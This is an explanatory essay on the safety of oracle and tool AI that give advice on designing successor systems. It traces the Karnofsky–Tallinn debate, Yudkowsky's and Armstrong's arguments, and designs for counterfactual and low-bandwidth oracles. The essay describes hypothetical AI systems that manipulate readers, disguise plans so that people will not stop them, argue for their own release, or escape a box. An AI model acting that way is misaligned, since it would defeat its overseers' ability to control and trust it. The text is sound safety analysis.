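# Oracle and tool AI that advise on their own design: safety and usefulness

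## What oracle and tool AI are, and why advice on their own design matters

An oracle AI only answers questions. A tool AI works out and displays options, or does one bounded job, and leaves action to people. Researchers who worry about very capable AI have proposed both as safer alternatives to an agent, an AI that chooses and carries out actions to pursue a goal. Most of these terms date from the early 2010s, before there were general-purpose systems to apply them to.

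A pocket calculator is an oracle for arithmetic. It answers the sum someone keys in and does nothing else. A route planner such as Google Maps is a tool. It compares roads and displays the best few, all of which the driver may ignore. A self-driving car is an agent, because once it has a destination it steers and brakes without anyone's approval. The car and the route planner may run much the same search for a route, but the car acts on the result. Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, distinguished tools from agents in this way in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), where he wrote that a tool summarises the result of its calculation for a user and an agent executes it.

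The border between oracle and tool is much less clear. A route planner is a tool, but it also answers the question "how do I get there?", as an oracle would. In *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* (2012), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the institute Karnofsky was criticising, called Karnofsky's tool a "planning Oracle". Most of the arguments apply to both, so "restricted system" here means either one.

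### Bostrom's classification

The best-known classification comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who in chapter 10 of *Superintelligence* (2014) sorted future systems far more intelligent than people into four types, or "castes". An oracle answers questions. A genie carries out a high-level command, then waits for the next one. A sovereign acts on its own in the world to pursue objectives that may be very long-range. A tool is a system that its builders did not design to show goal-directed behaviour.

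Genies and sovereigns are both agents in the sense given above, and Bostrom thought the distinction between them was slight. In Katja Grace's online reading group on the book, one participant classed industrial robots as present-day genies, and automated trading systems and self-driving cars as sovereigns (discussion under Grace's notes, *Superintelligence 15*, 2014). A self-driving car could count as either, since one that drives a passenger to an address and then parks looks much like a genie.

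The type of AI mainly affects which methods of control remain available. An oracle can do its whole job in a "box", with no network connection and no machinery to operate. Boxing works only partly for a genie and not at all for a sovereign, which by definition needs access to the world. Bostrom argued that an oracle also needs less understanding of what its users intend than a genie does. Its builders can restrict it further, for example to mathematics or to yes-or-no answers. He thought an oracle could still do harm, because a good one would give its owner great power and offer little protection if the owner asked foolish questions.

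Bostrom was more doubtful about tools. A tool able to solve hard, open-ended problems would need powerful internal search and planning. He feared that such a search could produce unintended agent-like behaviour in a system whose builders had taken no precautions against it. On that view, it might be better to build an agent on purpose, since an explicit agent structure can make a system more predictable and transparent. Whether the worry is right depends on how the tool works internally, which the term "tool" does not specify.

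In the chapter, Bostrom observed that anyone who wants to confine a genie very tightly might do better to deny it access to the world and ask it for blueprints. He also held that each type could more or less emulate the others, so they do not differ in what they can ultimately achieve. Grace explained that this is because people can use any one of them to make another. For example, people could ask an oracle that can supply blueprints for the blueprint of a sovereign.

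### The ordinary case for restriction

The argument for restricted systems is that a person decides whether to act on their output. Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford, gave a simple version of this argument in *Tools versus agents* (2012) before attacking it. Suppose someone asks a superintelligent system to prevent human suffering, and it finds that killing everyone and curing all diseases would both meet the request. An agent carries out whichever plan scores higher, while a tool prints both and people pick the cure. The mistake in the request does no harm, and the users learn to word it better.

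A person carrying out a tool's plan can also stop halfway. Armstrong imagined a plan to kill named people one after another. An agent could run it to the end, whereas people following it step by step would grow suspicious after the second death. But he concluded that if a tool scores plans by their final results, and people abandon plans that look bad, the plans with the best scores will be those that people don't want to stop until it is too late.

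The power to refuse a plan protects people only to the extent that they understand what they are approving. Armstrong expected a plan for a large goal to look like a list of instructions to implement an algorithm, fund a laboratory and email a politician, rather than something labelled "kill everyone". The same system would also write the summary of the expected outcome, and the user would be judging that summary. Yudkowsky gave the example of a DNA sequence that, according to the system, codes for a protein that cures cancer. If the user asks why, the honest answer depends on how the protein folds, which no human can work out unaided. Structure-prediction programs now do much of that check, but relying on them means trusting another AI. Yudkowsky wanted to know exactly what people gain by having a human approve an AI's suggestion, and admitted that he had not got far in saying it precisely.

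An oracle's answers can also affect events without anyone approving a plan. If a trusted oracle forecasts that a bank will fail, depositors may withdraw their money and cause the failure. This is a self-confirming prediction, a forecast that comes true because people act on it. Similarly, if an oracle is asked which approach to building AI will win out over the next five years, its answer might decide the outcome, since investors and engineers would follow it.

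*Thinking inside the box* (2012), an early paper on oracles by Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Bostrom, reviews methods of control and concludes that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but remains potentially dangerous. That seems about right for questions in general, but questions about AI design are harder.

### When the answer is another AI

Design advice is anything a restricted system outputs that people use to build or train a later AI. It may be a plan, a piece of code or a batch of training examples. The later AI is the successor, and the person who decides whether to carry out the advice is the reviewer.

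Advice on designing a successor differs from advice on designing a bridge because the successor goes on producing outputs that neither the adviser nor the reviewer has seen, in situations that neither considered. Approving the design amounts to approving all of that behaviour in advance. The people in Armstrong's example could stop after the second step, but the reviewer cannot unless someone has also built a means of stopping into the successor.

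The successor also does not automatically inherit the adviser's restriction. A system is usually an oracle because its builders connected it to a screen and nothing else. The text on that screen can still be the source code of a program that opens network connections and places orders. Someone has to restrict the successor separately, and it will be more capable than the system they knew how to restrict.

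The reviewer may also lack the competence to judge the advice. Bostrom saw answers that are hard to find but easy to verify as a way to get value even from an oracle that nobody trusts. For example, anyone can check the factors of a large number by multiplying them together. Similarly, a proof checker, a small program that verifies each step of a formal proof, can be used even if nobody trusts the proof's author. AI designs are only partly verifiable in this way. It is easy to find out whether the successor scores better on a given test by building it and running the test, but there may be no short calculation that shows whether it will behave well in untested conditions. People also ask for design advice when they could not have produced the design themselves, which makes it hard for them to judge the result.

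A tool AI may give design advice even when nobody asks for it. Armstrong pointed out that a very capable tool, when listing ways to reach almost any goal, will count itself and similar systems among the available resources. "Create an AI with these motivations" would then come near the top of the list for curing a disease or ending a war. He also argued that the tool's plans would tend to trick people into releasing it. Commenters on his post objected that this holds only if the tool scores a plan by the effects of showing it to people. If the tool instead reports which plans would work best if carried out, persuading people does not raise a plan's score. This is a good objection to the claim about trickery, but it doesn't refute the first point, because building a capable agent might in fact be the most effective plan, and a tool that reports accurately would then rank it first.

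### Four routes from output to successor

How much this matters depends on how the advice is turned into a successor. This can happen in four ways, which give the reviewer very different things to examine.

- A person carries out the suggestion. An engineer asks for a better training method, reads the answer and writes the code. The reviewer sees each piece of advice before it takes effect, and the pace is that of human reading.
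- A script carries it out. Someone connects the system's output to a program that edits the code and starts the next training run. The system still only makes suggestions, but nobody reads them in between. The reviewer's decision came earlier, in setting up the script and deciding when it should halt, and system and script taken together behave much like an agent.
- The system writes components, and people or programs test them and keep the ones that pass. It may produce thousands of versions of one small piece of software, far too many to read, while an automatic test picks the best. Here the test does most of the reviewing. It will catch whatever its author thought to measure.
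- The system's outputs become training data. A later model learns from a large body of its answers, which may be about cookery or tax law and contain no proposal about AI at all. There may be no design for a reviewer to approve or reject, and a rule against asking the system about its own design would not touch this route.

These routes can run together, and any of them can repeat. When each version gives the design advice for the next, the result is a self-improvement loop. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom treated the capacity for rapid self-improvement as the critical property that would let an early system set off an "intelligence explosion", a runaway growth in capability. A loop need not be rapid or run away to cause trouble, however. Reviewers in the fifth round may rely on analysis software from the fourth, so a fault that slipped through early can weaken the checks that come later.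 Nor is the raw material imaginary: today's leading models can already write and refine their own software, according to Scientific American's *Are We Seeing the First Steps Toward AI Superintelligence?*

### The dilemma, as stated in 2012

A commenter in the forum discussion of Karnofsky's essay argued that driving directions are probably harmless, but that people will want the most powerful systems to produce large, complicated plans, which they will follow without really understanding them. The commenter warned that a clever enough plan could lead people to hand over control of the world without noticing, and that this would be much easier to bring about if they let the system tell them how to improve its own design. The commenter concluded that if self-improving AI turns out to be vastly better than every other kind, a tool AI is probably unsafe unless its makers make it ineffective.

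Letting an oracle or tool AI advise on its own design weakens the protection its restrictions provide, but a developer who forbids the advice may fall behind someone else's unrestricted system. The risk of falling behind depends on self-improvement bringing large gains, which the comment assumed without argument. If the gains are modest, a developer could forbid design advice and lose little. The comment also treats permission as all or nothing, when a developer could allow only some kinds of advice, limit the number of rounds, or accept only designs that come with some form of evidence. Most of the serious proposals set partial limits like these, and each is safer but slower, narrower in scope or more reliant on human labour.

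To judge such a proposal, we need to ask whether the adviser is safe, whether the successor is safe, and whether the arrangement is still useful. Answering one of these questions does not settle the others, though people often argue as if it did. An entirely honest oracle, asked for the most profitable design for a trading agent, may supply one that wrecks a market. An untrustworthy adviser may still help produce a safe successor if people can check its advice completely. A calculator is about as safe as an adviser can be, but it contributes almost nothing to the design of the next AI.

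Usefulness also depends on what other people are building. Grace noted that human oversight is slow and the supply of overseers is limited, so well-supervised systems could be unable to compete with more autonomous ones, even where these drawbacks are small compared with the catastrophe that oversight guards against. A developer who checks every design by hand may therefore have an excellent safety record but no influence on which successor system the world uses.

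## Karnofsky's planning tool and its stopping rule for self-improvement

In May 2011 Holden Karnofsky was deciding whether the Singularity Institute, the small research group where Yudkowsky worked, deserved donors' money. He phoned Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who had helped build Skype and who supported the institute, and they kept arguing by email until late June. The published exchange, Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011), contains an unusually concrete design for a tool AI. Much of it concerns what would happen if the tool's owner asked it to improve itself.

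On the telephone, Karnofsky asked Tallinn why nobody could build a computer that predicts what the world would look like after each possible action and reports the result instead of acting on it. Tallinn worried that a powerful program might take over more and more hardware to finish its calculation or check the answer. He thought such side effects would be very hard to rule out in a system that could rewrite its own code. Karnofsky replied that once people understood arithmetic well enough to program it, computers surpassed them almost immediately, without having to rewrite themselves. He argued that if people came to understand prediction equally well, they could program that too. He called the imagined result the "Google Maps AGI", where AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, a system that can do the whole range of human intellectual work.

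### The program, line by line

On 18 May Karnofsky wrote the design out as pseudocode, a sketch in the form of a computer program. With simpler names, it looks like this:

```
goal = understand(request)
for each plan in possible_plans:
    outcome = predict(plan, data)
    score   = goal(outcome)
    if score > best_score: keep this plan and its score
report(best_plan)
```

The first line turns the user's request into a utility function, a rule that assigns a number to each described outcome. Karnofsky thought that ordinary human skill at understanding a speaker would be enough for this step. The next line goes through a fixed list of possible plans. For each plan, `predict` works out what would happen, using a fixed body of data too large for any person to take in. According to Karnofsky, only this step had to exceed what people and computers could do at the time. The program then scores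 the outcome and keeps the plan if it beats the best so far.

The last line displays the winning plan step by step, with its predictions for different times and conditions, much as a route planner draws the route on a map. The user can add a constraint or change the request and run the program again.

A programmer can turn this tool into an agent by changing only the last line, from `report(best_plan)` to `execute(best_plan)`. Karnofsky inferred that wherever programmers can separate the calculation from the action, they can leave the action out. He made this argument in a part of his 2012 essay that a forum user reposted as *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*. He also saw no reason to expect deliberate trickery from the tool, because displaying a result does not involve maximising anything.

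The program is also designed to work from fixed data and not to seek more, since seeking more would be a kind of action. If more data would help, it can print a suggestion about what to collect and why, and people can decide whether to collect it.

Tallinn said that `predict` was the line that worried him, and later compared it to a rug under which the design had swept every potential problem. A commenter on the reposted essay made the complaint more precise by noting that `predict(plan)` could mean either "what would happen if people carried out this plan" or "what would happen if this program printed this plan". The two differ whenever people react to the printed words. Under the second reading, the program will choose plans partly for their influence on the reader, even though its last line only reports. The pseudocode doesn't specify which one `predict` computes, and much of the later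 argument depends on this.

### Three scenarios and a master program

A few days before the pseudocode, Tallinn had set out what could happen with an oracle of this kind:

1. The oracle cannot predict what changes to its own code and hardware would do. In that case it is not really more powerful than the people who made it.
2. The oracle can predict those effects better than its developers can, and it makes the changes, gaining power each time. This is the classic runaway.
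3. The oracle could work out improvements to itself but does not make them.

At first Tallinn supposed that an oracle with this ability would leave its code alone only if its builders had installed some protective mechanism. Karnofsky saw no need for one. His program took in data, printed a prediction and contained no instruction to do anything else. Tallinn accepted the correction, but he thought the arrangement was inherently unstable, because anyone could connect the oracle to a trivial "master" program. Such a program might need only a few lines:

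```
repeat:
    patch = ask(oracle, "How could your code predict better?")
    install(patch, oracle)
```

In this setup, the oracle's code changes with every pass, as in the runaway scenario, even though nobody has altered its own instructions and it still only answers questions. The master program could also pursue some other measurable goal. Tallinn imagined one that kept querying the oracle about which data packets to send over the internet to reduce atmospheric oxygen.

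Karnofsky replied that Google Maps doesn't drive anyone's car unless the owner hooks the car up to it, which is "neither easy nor tempting to any reasonable person". When Tallinn pressed him, he agreed that adding such a connection would probably turn the tool into something that acts on its own. But he was more worried that a greedy or malicious owner could ask for a plan to take over the world and then follow it, which he thought no research into giving AI benevolent goals would prevent.

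This reply accepts that the tool is dangerous in the wrong hands, but it does not answer Tallinn's point about instability, which applies to well-meaning owners too. An owner who wants better medical advice has an obvious reason to want a better adviser, and may see installing the adviser's suggested changes to itself as routine maintenance.

### What an owner would ask for first

Tallinn thought that a developer unconcerned about safety would find self-improvement "by far the lowest hanging fruit". He compared it to programmers using a compiler, which translates source code into machine code, to compile new versions of itself.

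Karnofsky expected the owner of a working Google Maps AGI to want medical advances or superweapons as soon as possible, and to check whether the tool could already provide them before asking it to improve itself. He thought that a program capable of writing a better general intelligence could probably do those things already. In the 2012 essay, this became the claim that useful self-improvement would arrive with strong AGI or after it. The owner might also be afraid to let the tool change itself. With even a week's lead over everyone else, he could use the tool to make that lead unbeatable without ever changing its code.

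Karnofsky also doubted that the tool could improve itself easily. A chess program can learn by trial and error because its programmers know the rules and can simulate millions of games, but nobody can simulate the whole world in which a general intelligence has to succeed. He expected the first version of `predict` to copy the human brain's method of prediction, which evolution had tested against reality for millions of years. Even a cleverer program might need a long trial of its own to tell whether a proposed change improved prediction in every field.

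Tallinn replied that human reasoning is recent in evolutionary terms, so it is unlikely to be near the best possible. Evolution also built it from unsuitable materials and selected for the survival of genes, not for clear thinking. He argued that a non-human mind would have different strengths, such as following very long chains of inference, and would probably find easy gains that people had missed. He added that the tool did not have to improve itself, because writing a different AGI would be enough.

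The disagreement seems to be about whether self-improvement is one very hard feat or many small jobs. If it means writing a better general intelligence unaided, Karnofsky's ordering is plausible, because a program that can do this can probably do most other things. If it means tasks like speeding up a routine or cleaning a dataset, a system can help long before it can cure diseases. Tallinn pictured development in this second way, as a long process like any complex software project, in which the team would take whatever programming help it could get.

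Karnofsky allowed for some of this. He said he would bet that developers would ask an early AGI how to improve itself and then consider its suggestions, or build specialised programs to run loops on particular parts of the work. So both men expected AI to give design advice, and the open question was how much of it people would review.

Tallinn suspected that the Google Maps AGI only looked safe. He thought either it was weak in some crucial skill, such as programming or predicting people, and was safe for that reason, or it was a full oracle that seemed harmless only because he and Karnofsky kept imagining narrow questions for it. Karnofsky denied that his tool had to be narrow. He thought improving the prediction method was difficult for reasons that had little to do with programming skill.

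Tallinn and Karnofsky still disagreed widely at the end of their exchange. Tallinn summed up Karnofsky's position as being nearly certain that the first AGI would be a planning tool, that it would have no side effects, and that nobody would use it to create another kind of AGI. Tallinn gave that combination less than a 10% chance because so many things had to hold at once, and probably less than 1% once he considered the other evidence. Karnofsky said the summary wasn't exactly his view but might be close enough for their purposes. He put more weight on the possibility that specialised AI would make the institute's research obsolete before anyone built an AGI.

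### The stopping rule

Karnofsky described how he would run a self-improvement loop if he had to. In the 2011 version, an unscrupulous owner has the program modify `predict` and then calculate a plan for taking over the world. If the plan is fast enough and the program's confidence is high enough, the loop ends and the program displays the plan. Otherwise, the program modifies `predict` again. The 2012 essay gives a more general rule, in which people could plug a tool into a self-improvement process that would stop after a set number of rounds or at a set "intelligence threshold" and produce a new tool.

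He meant this to answer people who said that a self-improving AI must be an agent, and it does. The loop rewrites `predict` but never touches `report`, so every successor keeps the restriction and still ends by reporting. This depends on keeping the counter and the last line out of the loop's reach, and on each new `predict` doing nothing except return a prediction. The second condition is harder to confirm after a program has made many rounds of changes than when a person has just written the code.

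Stopping after a fixed number of rounds requires no judgement, but it doesn't limit how capable the final version becomes. An intelligence threshold does, if there is a good test for intelligence and no single round far exceeds the threshold. The 2011 stopping condition is the weakest, because it relies on confidence reported by the function that the loop has just modified. A bad round that made `predict` overconfident would satisfy the condition, and the loop would stop with the faulty version in place.

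Until it stops, Karnofsky's loop is the same as Tallinn's master program. If no one reviews the changes between rounds, a fault in any of them can carry through to the end. A comment on Stuart Armstrong's 2014 post *Tools want to become agents* gives an example. A machine has one module for type A problems and another for type B. Its owner asks for the cheapest solution to a type A problem, so the machine sells the type B module on eBay. That day's test goes well, and the owner discovers the loss only when a type B problem turns up.

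Such risks add up over repeated rounds. Suppose each round has a 2% chance of introducing an unnoticed fault that stays in every later version. If the rounds are independent, the chance of at least one such fault after *n* rounds is 1 − 0.98ⁿ. The 2% rate and the lower rate in this table are only illustrations.

| Rounds before stopping | Chance of a lasting fault, at 2% per round | Chance of a lasting fault, at 0.2% per round |
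|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0.2% |
| 10 | 18% | 2% |
| 35 | 51% | 7% |
| 100 | 87% | 18% |

Stopping at 10 rounds instead of 35 cuts the risk from about one in two to less than one in five, but gives up whatever the other 25 rounds would have gained. If each round made the tool 10% better by some measure, ten rounds would multiply its performance by 2.6 and 35 rounds by 28. An owner with a competitor would find it hard to stop at ten. Better checking makes the choice much easier, because at a risk of 0.2% per round, 35 rounds carry less risk than four rounds at 2%.

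The assumption of independence does not account for later versions being more capable and stranger, which makes reviewers likely to miss more. If the chance of a fault starts at 2% per round and doubles after every ten rounds, the risk of at least one fault over 35 rounds is about 90%.

Faults may also share a cause. If reviewers share a blind spot, they may miss the same mistake in every round or never encounter it. If the average rate stays at 2% per round, this makes a fault less likely to appear somewhere in the series, but a series that does go wrong may go wrong in every round. A loop that keeps whatever scores well will also favour a fault that raises the score, so faults are not random in the way the calculation assumes. But a more capable version might find and repair earlier mistakes, a possibility excluded by defining the faults as "lasting".

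The stopping rule is therefore useful because it limits how many times things can go wrong, but someone still has to examine the result to find out whether anything already has.

### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky's *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* is mainly about the parts of the pseudocode that are written in ordinary English. He identified four that nobody had explained how to build: the understanding of the user's goal, the model of the world, the search for a plan and the explanation at the end.

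He first noted that even Google Maps does not search every route, and a program that makes general plans could not come close to searching every plan. With 100 options at each of 20 steps, there are 10⁴⁰ combinations. A real planner has to use shortcuts, so the plan it produces depends on which plans its search method can easily find as well as on the user's goal.

His main example was the Rubik's Cube. People can work out what a given sequence of turns will do, but they can't look at two positions and see the smallest number of turns between them. It took mathematicians 15 years to prove that some position needs at least 20 moves, and another 15 to produce a computer algorithm that solves any position in 20 or fewer. Human brains can't find such solutions with their native planning ability, so people studied the structure of the puzzle and wrote a program that works in a different and better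 way. To outdo humanity on such problems, a planning oracle must therefore be able to do original computer science and write its own code.

This undermines Karnofsky's picture of a human prediction method running on faster hardware. It also makes answering a question much harder to distinguish from self-improvement. If the tool has to invent and run new algorithms to answer a hard question, it already contains a very good AI programmer, whatever the owner decides about its permanent code. Yudkowsky conceded that people might build a smarter-than-human oracle without self-improvement, though he thought it unlikely.

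The `report` line was no simpler. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, might recommend moving a pawn, but its full reason would be a tree of billions of possible move sequences. Users who are tired of taking such answers on faith will ask for plans they can understand. Somebody then has to decide what makes one explanation better than another, and Yudkowsky argued that the obvious choices go wrong:

- The program could choose explanations that make the user's beliefs match reality. He borrowed an example from a commenter, in which a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The program says that death is certain and close, the patient despairs and commits suicide, and the disease is gone at no cost. The forecast made itself true.
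- The program could choose explanations that lead to good results. It might then print something false because believing it would have good effects.
- The program could choose explanations that make the user happy. The pressure is then towards persuading people to take drugs.

Karnofsky answered in the comments that the display did not need to optimise anything. He used AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical definition of an ideal agent, to show how this might work. The program would compute AIXI's best policy, and a fixed procedure would print it and answer questions about its effects. People would adjust the program until the policy looked safe, carry it out by other means, and automate more of the process only after the process had repeatedly given good results.

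Yudkowsky replied that there would be nothing to print, because AIXI predicts its sensory inputs by combining an enormous number of programs, which may represent the world in any way. He also thought that "what will be its effect?" is a harder question than it sounds, because people mean the effects they care about. For example, one of two plans for getting a grandmother out of a burning house might destroy her music collection. A program that doesn't represent the music as important may omit this effect, while one that lists every physical change will never finish.

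Karnofsky pointed out that people routinely use software whose calculations they can't read. Google Maps, for example, displays a map that shows users what it recommends and roughly why. He is right that a display can be useful without exposing the whole calculation. But drivers know in advance what they want from a route, and they soon find out whether the map was right. Someone reviewing the design of a successor AI has neither advantage. Yudkowsky's objections show that a harmless final step, such as displaying the plan, is not enough to make a planning tool safe, though they don't prove that such a tool must be dangerous.

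### "Turn me into an agent"

*Tools want to become agents* builds on Armstrong's earlier point that a capable tool would count itself among the available resources. The best plan uses the owner's resources most efficiently, and the AI is an unusually effective resource, so for almost any goal the best plan would be to turn the tool into an agent with that goal. Armstrong expected this to become more true as the AI became smarter.

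This need not be explicit in the plan. The plan might be complicated and have this result as a side effect, or it might involve copying the tool's software into a different design. It might also lead people to consult the tool constantly and always follow its advice, which would have much the same effect.

Several commenters disagreed. One argued that a tool told to do some finite task "and stop" would not create an agent, because the agent would not stop. Someone replied in the thread that telling the tool to suggest a plan and stop does not limit what the plan contains. This seems right, since a program can print a blueprint for something that never stops and then finish running.

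Another commenter accepted that an oracle might recommend removing its own restrictions but saw no reason for it to be sneaky, since disguising the recommendation would only make it a less direct way to cure cancer. Armstrong answered by comparing two plans that both make the AI an agent and give it resources. Plan A comes with an accurate description, while plan B is described as a way to give everyone a hug and a pony. The program predicts that people will halt plan A when they realise what they are doing, and that nobody will object to plan B until it is too late. It therefore scores plan B higher without any intention to deceive.

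Like Armstrong's 2012 claim about trickery, this holds only if `predict` computes the effect of printing the plan. A designer who knows this can try to prevent `predict` from computing that effect, but plan A remains either way.

A third objection was that agents are harder to predict than tools, so a tool would prefer to build more tools and make sure they reported truthfully. Someone replied that the tool could instead redesign itself as an agent obedient to one particular goal. Another commenter argued that agents are useful only for open-ended goals, such as making as much money as possible, and that looking up a route isn't open-ended. The reply was that Google's engineers had narrowed the options beforehand, and that doing this safely for a general system is the hard part. Even with that work done, route planners have sent drivers into water and the wrong way down one-way streets.

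A reply defending the post conceded that the argument holds in a toy example with one clear tool and one clear agent, and that how far it applies to the real world would take much longer to answer. The argument applies only if the search is wide enough to include changes to the tool itself and the score rewards autonomy. An owner could exclude such changes from the permitted plans. That would block an open request for release, but it would do little about a plan that merely makes people increasingly dependent on the tool's advice.

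### How the predictions have fared

The general-purpose systems that arrived about ten years after Karnofsky's essay looked a lot like tools. A chatbot such as ChatGPT answered in a text window and did nothing else. In 2023, Ben West asked who had been right in *Can we evaluate the “tool versus agent” AGI prediction?* One commenter there thought both sides had been fairly wrong, because the systems were far more general than the tool camp had expected but also extremely non-agentic. The commenter had assumed that so much general ability would require agency. On this narrow point the evidence favoured Karnofsky, who had denied that an AGI must be an agent.

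But another commenter observed that people were already turning these models into agents as fast as they could, because there was so much money in it. The usual method is close to Tallinn's master program. A script passes the model's output to other software, returns the result to the model and prompts it for the next step. Karnofsky had thought that hooking up the car to the planning tool would be neither easy nor tempting, but the equivalent step for language models proved to be both.

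Karnofsky changed his own mind well before this. In 2012 he guessed that the distinction between tools and agents might explain why so few AI experts were worried, but he withdrew that guess in *Three Key Issues I’ve Changed My Mind About* (2016). His longer account, Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, also gives technical reasons. Reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding the results of its behaviour, might make an effective agent much easier to build than an effective tool. Reinforcement learning and deep learning, the training of large neural networks, made it extremely hard to see how a system reaches its outputs. He still thought the tool approach had some potential but saw a greater risk that it would prove infeasible.

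The last line of the pseudocode has held up better than the lines above it. Developers can still choose not to connect a neural network's output to anything, but they cannot inspect the network and find separate steps for understanding, predicting and scoring, as they could have with Karnofsky's program.

Karnofsky's prediction about the order of events looks wrong for self-improvement in small pieces. Companies began using language models to help write the software for later models while those models were still unreliable at many other things, and long before any could cure every disease. Tallinn's comparison with compilers fits this much better. The stronger version of Karnofsky's claim, about a program that redesigns general intelligence without human help, has not yet had a clear test. He was also too confident that superhuman programs would come mainly from people writing the right algorithm.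 In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero reached superhuman chess by playing against itself, given only the rules, although chess is the kind of closed, well-understood world in which he had said this could work.

Yudkowsky was right that powerful systems would have to write new programs and that people would struggle to follow their reasoning. He was less right that self-improvement would be needed along the way. Language models acquired their general abilities through training procedures that people designed, and a model does not rewrite itself when it answers a question. These models also take instructions less literally than much of the early discussion assumed. A commenter under West's post said that a robot running on such a model, if told to fill a cauldron, would probably fill it without flooding the room. The commenter added that this does not settle what more capable systems might do, or whether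 they might deceive people.

Armstrong's argument has the least direct support so far. A chatbot asked how to treat a disease does not normally propose that someone turn it into an agent. This is probably because its developers trained it to imitate human writing and to give answers that people rate highly, so it doesn't search all possible plans for the one with the best outcome. Armstrong's argument applies to systems that do search this way, and developers move closer to building them when they train models on whether a long task succeeded.

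## Armstrong's oracles: limiting what an answer can gain for the system

Armstrong's argument about a tool that disguises its plans applies to any system that scores its answers by what readers will do with them. An oracle with goals of its own can pursue them by influencing its readers, even if it can only communicate through a text screen. *Thinking inside the box* reviews ways to prevent this, and a shorter companion paper, *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, explains why it would be hard. The companion paper cites an experiment in which Yudkowsky played an AI locked in a box and other people played its gatekeeper. Each gatekeeper would receive $10 for keeping him in, but he persuaded them to let him out in three of five attempts. A very capable oracle should be much more persuasive than Yudkowsky.

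According to the companion paper, a sufficiently able AI would probably help develop better AI. The paper mentions the statistician I. J. Good's 1965 idea that this could lead to an intelligence explosion, but doesn't rely on it because how fast researchers think may not be what limits hardware progress.

It also argues that a safe oracle is easier to build than a safe autonomous AI. Libertarians, communists and religious groups would want an autonomous AI to have different values, but they could all agree that a safe oracle stays in its box and answers accurately. This advantage disappears if they ask the oracle to design an agent, because they then have to agree on the agent's values.

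One safeguard the paper proposes is to check a random sample of the oracle's answers, chosen after it has given them. If 1,000 sampled answers all prove correct, the error rate is probably below about 0.3%, however many questions people ask. This works when people ask many similar questions that they could answer themselves given enough time. It doesn't work for a developer who asks for one successor a year, because there are too few answers to sample.

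### An oracle that would escape if it could

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, tried to remove the oracle's reason to manipulate anyone. They started from the worst case, an oracle of unlimited intelligence that maximises its reward. It can choose among ordinary outputs o₁, o₂, …, oₙ and at least one further output, *e*, that would lead people to release it. Once free, it could give itself the highest possible reward, so it will choose *e* whatever the question. They reasoned that a method that works under these assumptions should also work for weaker systems.

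One way to make *e* worthless is to switch the oracle off before anyone reads its answer and never give it a reward. But a good answer would then be worthless to the oracle too, so it would have no reason to give one. Their two designs solve this problem in different ways.

### Rewarding only the answers nobody reads

The first design is the counterfactual oracle. After the oracle answers, a random process hides the answer from everyone in a small fraction of cases. Armstrong and O'Rourke call this an erasure.

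- Without an erasure, the oracle shuts down with a reward of zero, and people read the answer afterwards.
- With an erasure, nobody ever reads the answer. An automatic system waits to see what happens in the world, compares it with the answer and rewards the oracle for accuracy.

Suppose the question is about some quantity *F*, such as a company's share price in three months. Let *o* be the oracle's answer, and let *I*ᴇ be 1 if an erasure happens and 0 if it doesn't. The reward is

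```
R = I_E × S(F, o)
```

Here *S* is a proper scoring rule, a formula whose expected value is highest when *o* equals the expected value of *F*. Any strictly convex, differentiable function *g* gives one:

```
S(F, o) = g(o) + (F − o) × g′(o)
```

If *g*(*o*) = *o*², this equals 2*Fo* − *o*². When nobody reads the answer, it cannot change *F*², so we can subtract *F*² to get −(*F* − *o*)². The oracle therefore loses reward in proportion to the square of its error.

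Manipulating readers would lower the oracle's expected reward. Suppose, for example, that erasures happen 1% of the time, the expected share price if nobody reads the answer is $100, and an answer of $140 would lead to the oracle's release. In the 99% of cases where people read the answer, the oracle has already shut down with a reward of zero, so the release adds nothing to its reward. In the other 1%, nobody reads the answer, so it can't cause a release, and the error reduces the oracle's reward by an extra 40², or 1,600. On average, the false answer lowers its reward by 16 units, so its best choice is $100.

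In general, the oracle reports E(*F* | *E*), the expected value of *F* given an erasure. Nobody reads *o* after an erasure, so *o* does not influence *F*, and the oracle has no incentive to look for a self-confirming prediction.

The drawback is that the answer predicts what would happen if nobody saw it. In a small experiment, Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a neural network to forecast the profits of 26 invented companies. If the forecast stayed hidden, company number *i* made a profit of 26 − *i*. If investors saw the forecast, the profit was 70% of that figure plus 60% of the forecast, so a company that would have made 6 made 7.8 when investors saw a forecast of 6. The network learned to forecast profits almost perfectly when its forecasts were hidden, but the forecasts that investors saw stayed wrong.

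The safety argument depends on the oracle caring only about the reward in its current episode, which runs from the question to the reward or shutdown. If it valued anything later, such as the reward of a future copy, it could gain by influencing readers. The oracle must also be unable to tamper with the automatic scoring system. After an erasure, people must not ask a second oracle the same question. If they did, the first oracle could foresee it, and its answer would then describe a world in which people had acted on the second oracle's answer.

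### Choosing from a short list

The second design is the low-bandwidth oracle. People write a list of permitted answers, *L*, which they believe contains nothing that could lead to an escape. The oracle picks one, people read it and act on it, and the oracle receives its reward before the episode ends. If the question is which company's shares will do best over the next week, the reward could be

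```
R(o) = (|L| − r(o)) / (|L| − 1)
```

where |*L*| is the number of companies listed and *r*(*o*) is the final rank of the one the oracle chose. Picking the best company earns 1 and picking the worst earns 0.

Escape would still earn this oracle a high reward, but *e* is not on the list, so the oracle cannot choose it. Its safety therefore depends on the people who write the list. In the most extreme version, they allow only "yes" and "no". They could also estimate the length of the shortest dangerous message and allow only shorter ones.

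This design also needs a short horizon. An oracle that optimized for its total reward over many questions could give a series of individually harmless answers whose combined effect is dangerous.

People read this oracle's answer before the result is known, so the oracle can earn reward from self-confirming predictions, for instance by naming a company whose shares investors then buy. Armstrong and O'Rourke recommend asking questions whose best answer stays the best after the oracle gives it. They also suggest a way to score answers that have no obvious measure of success. For example, people could fund the research project the oracle chooses and another picked at random, then reward the oracle according to how much better its choice did.

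### Asking for a successor

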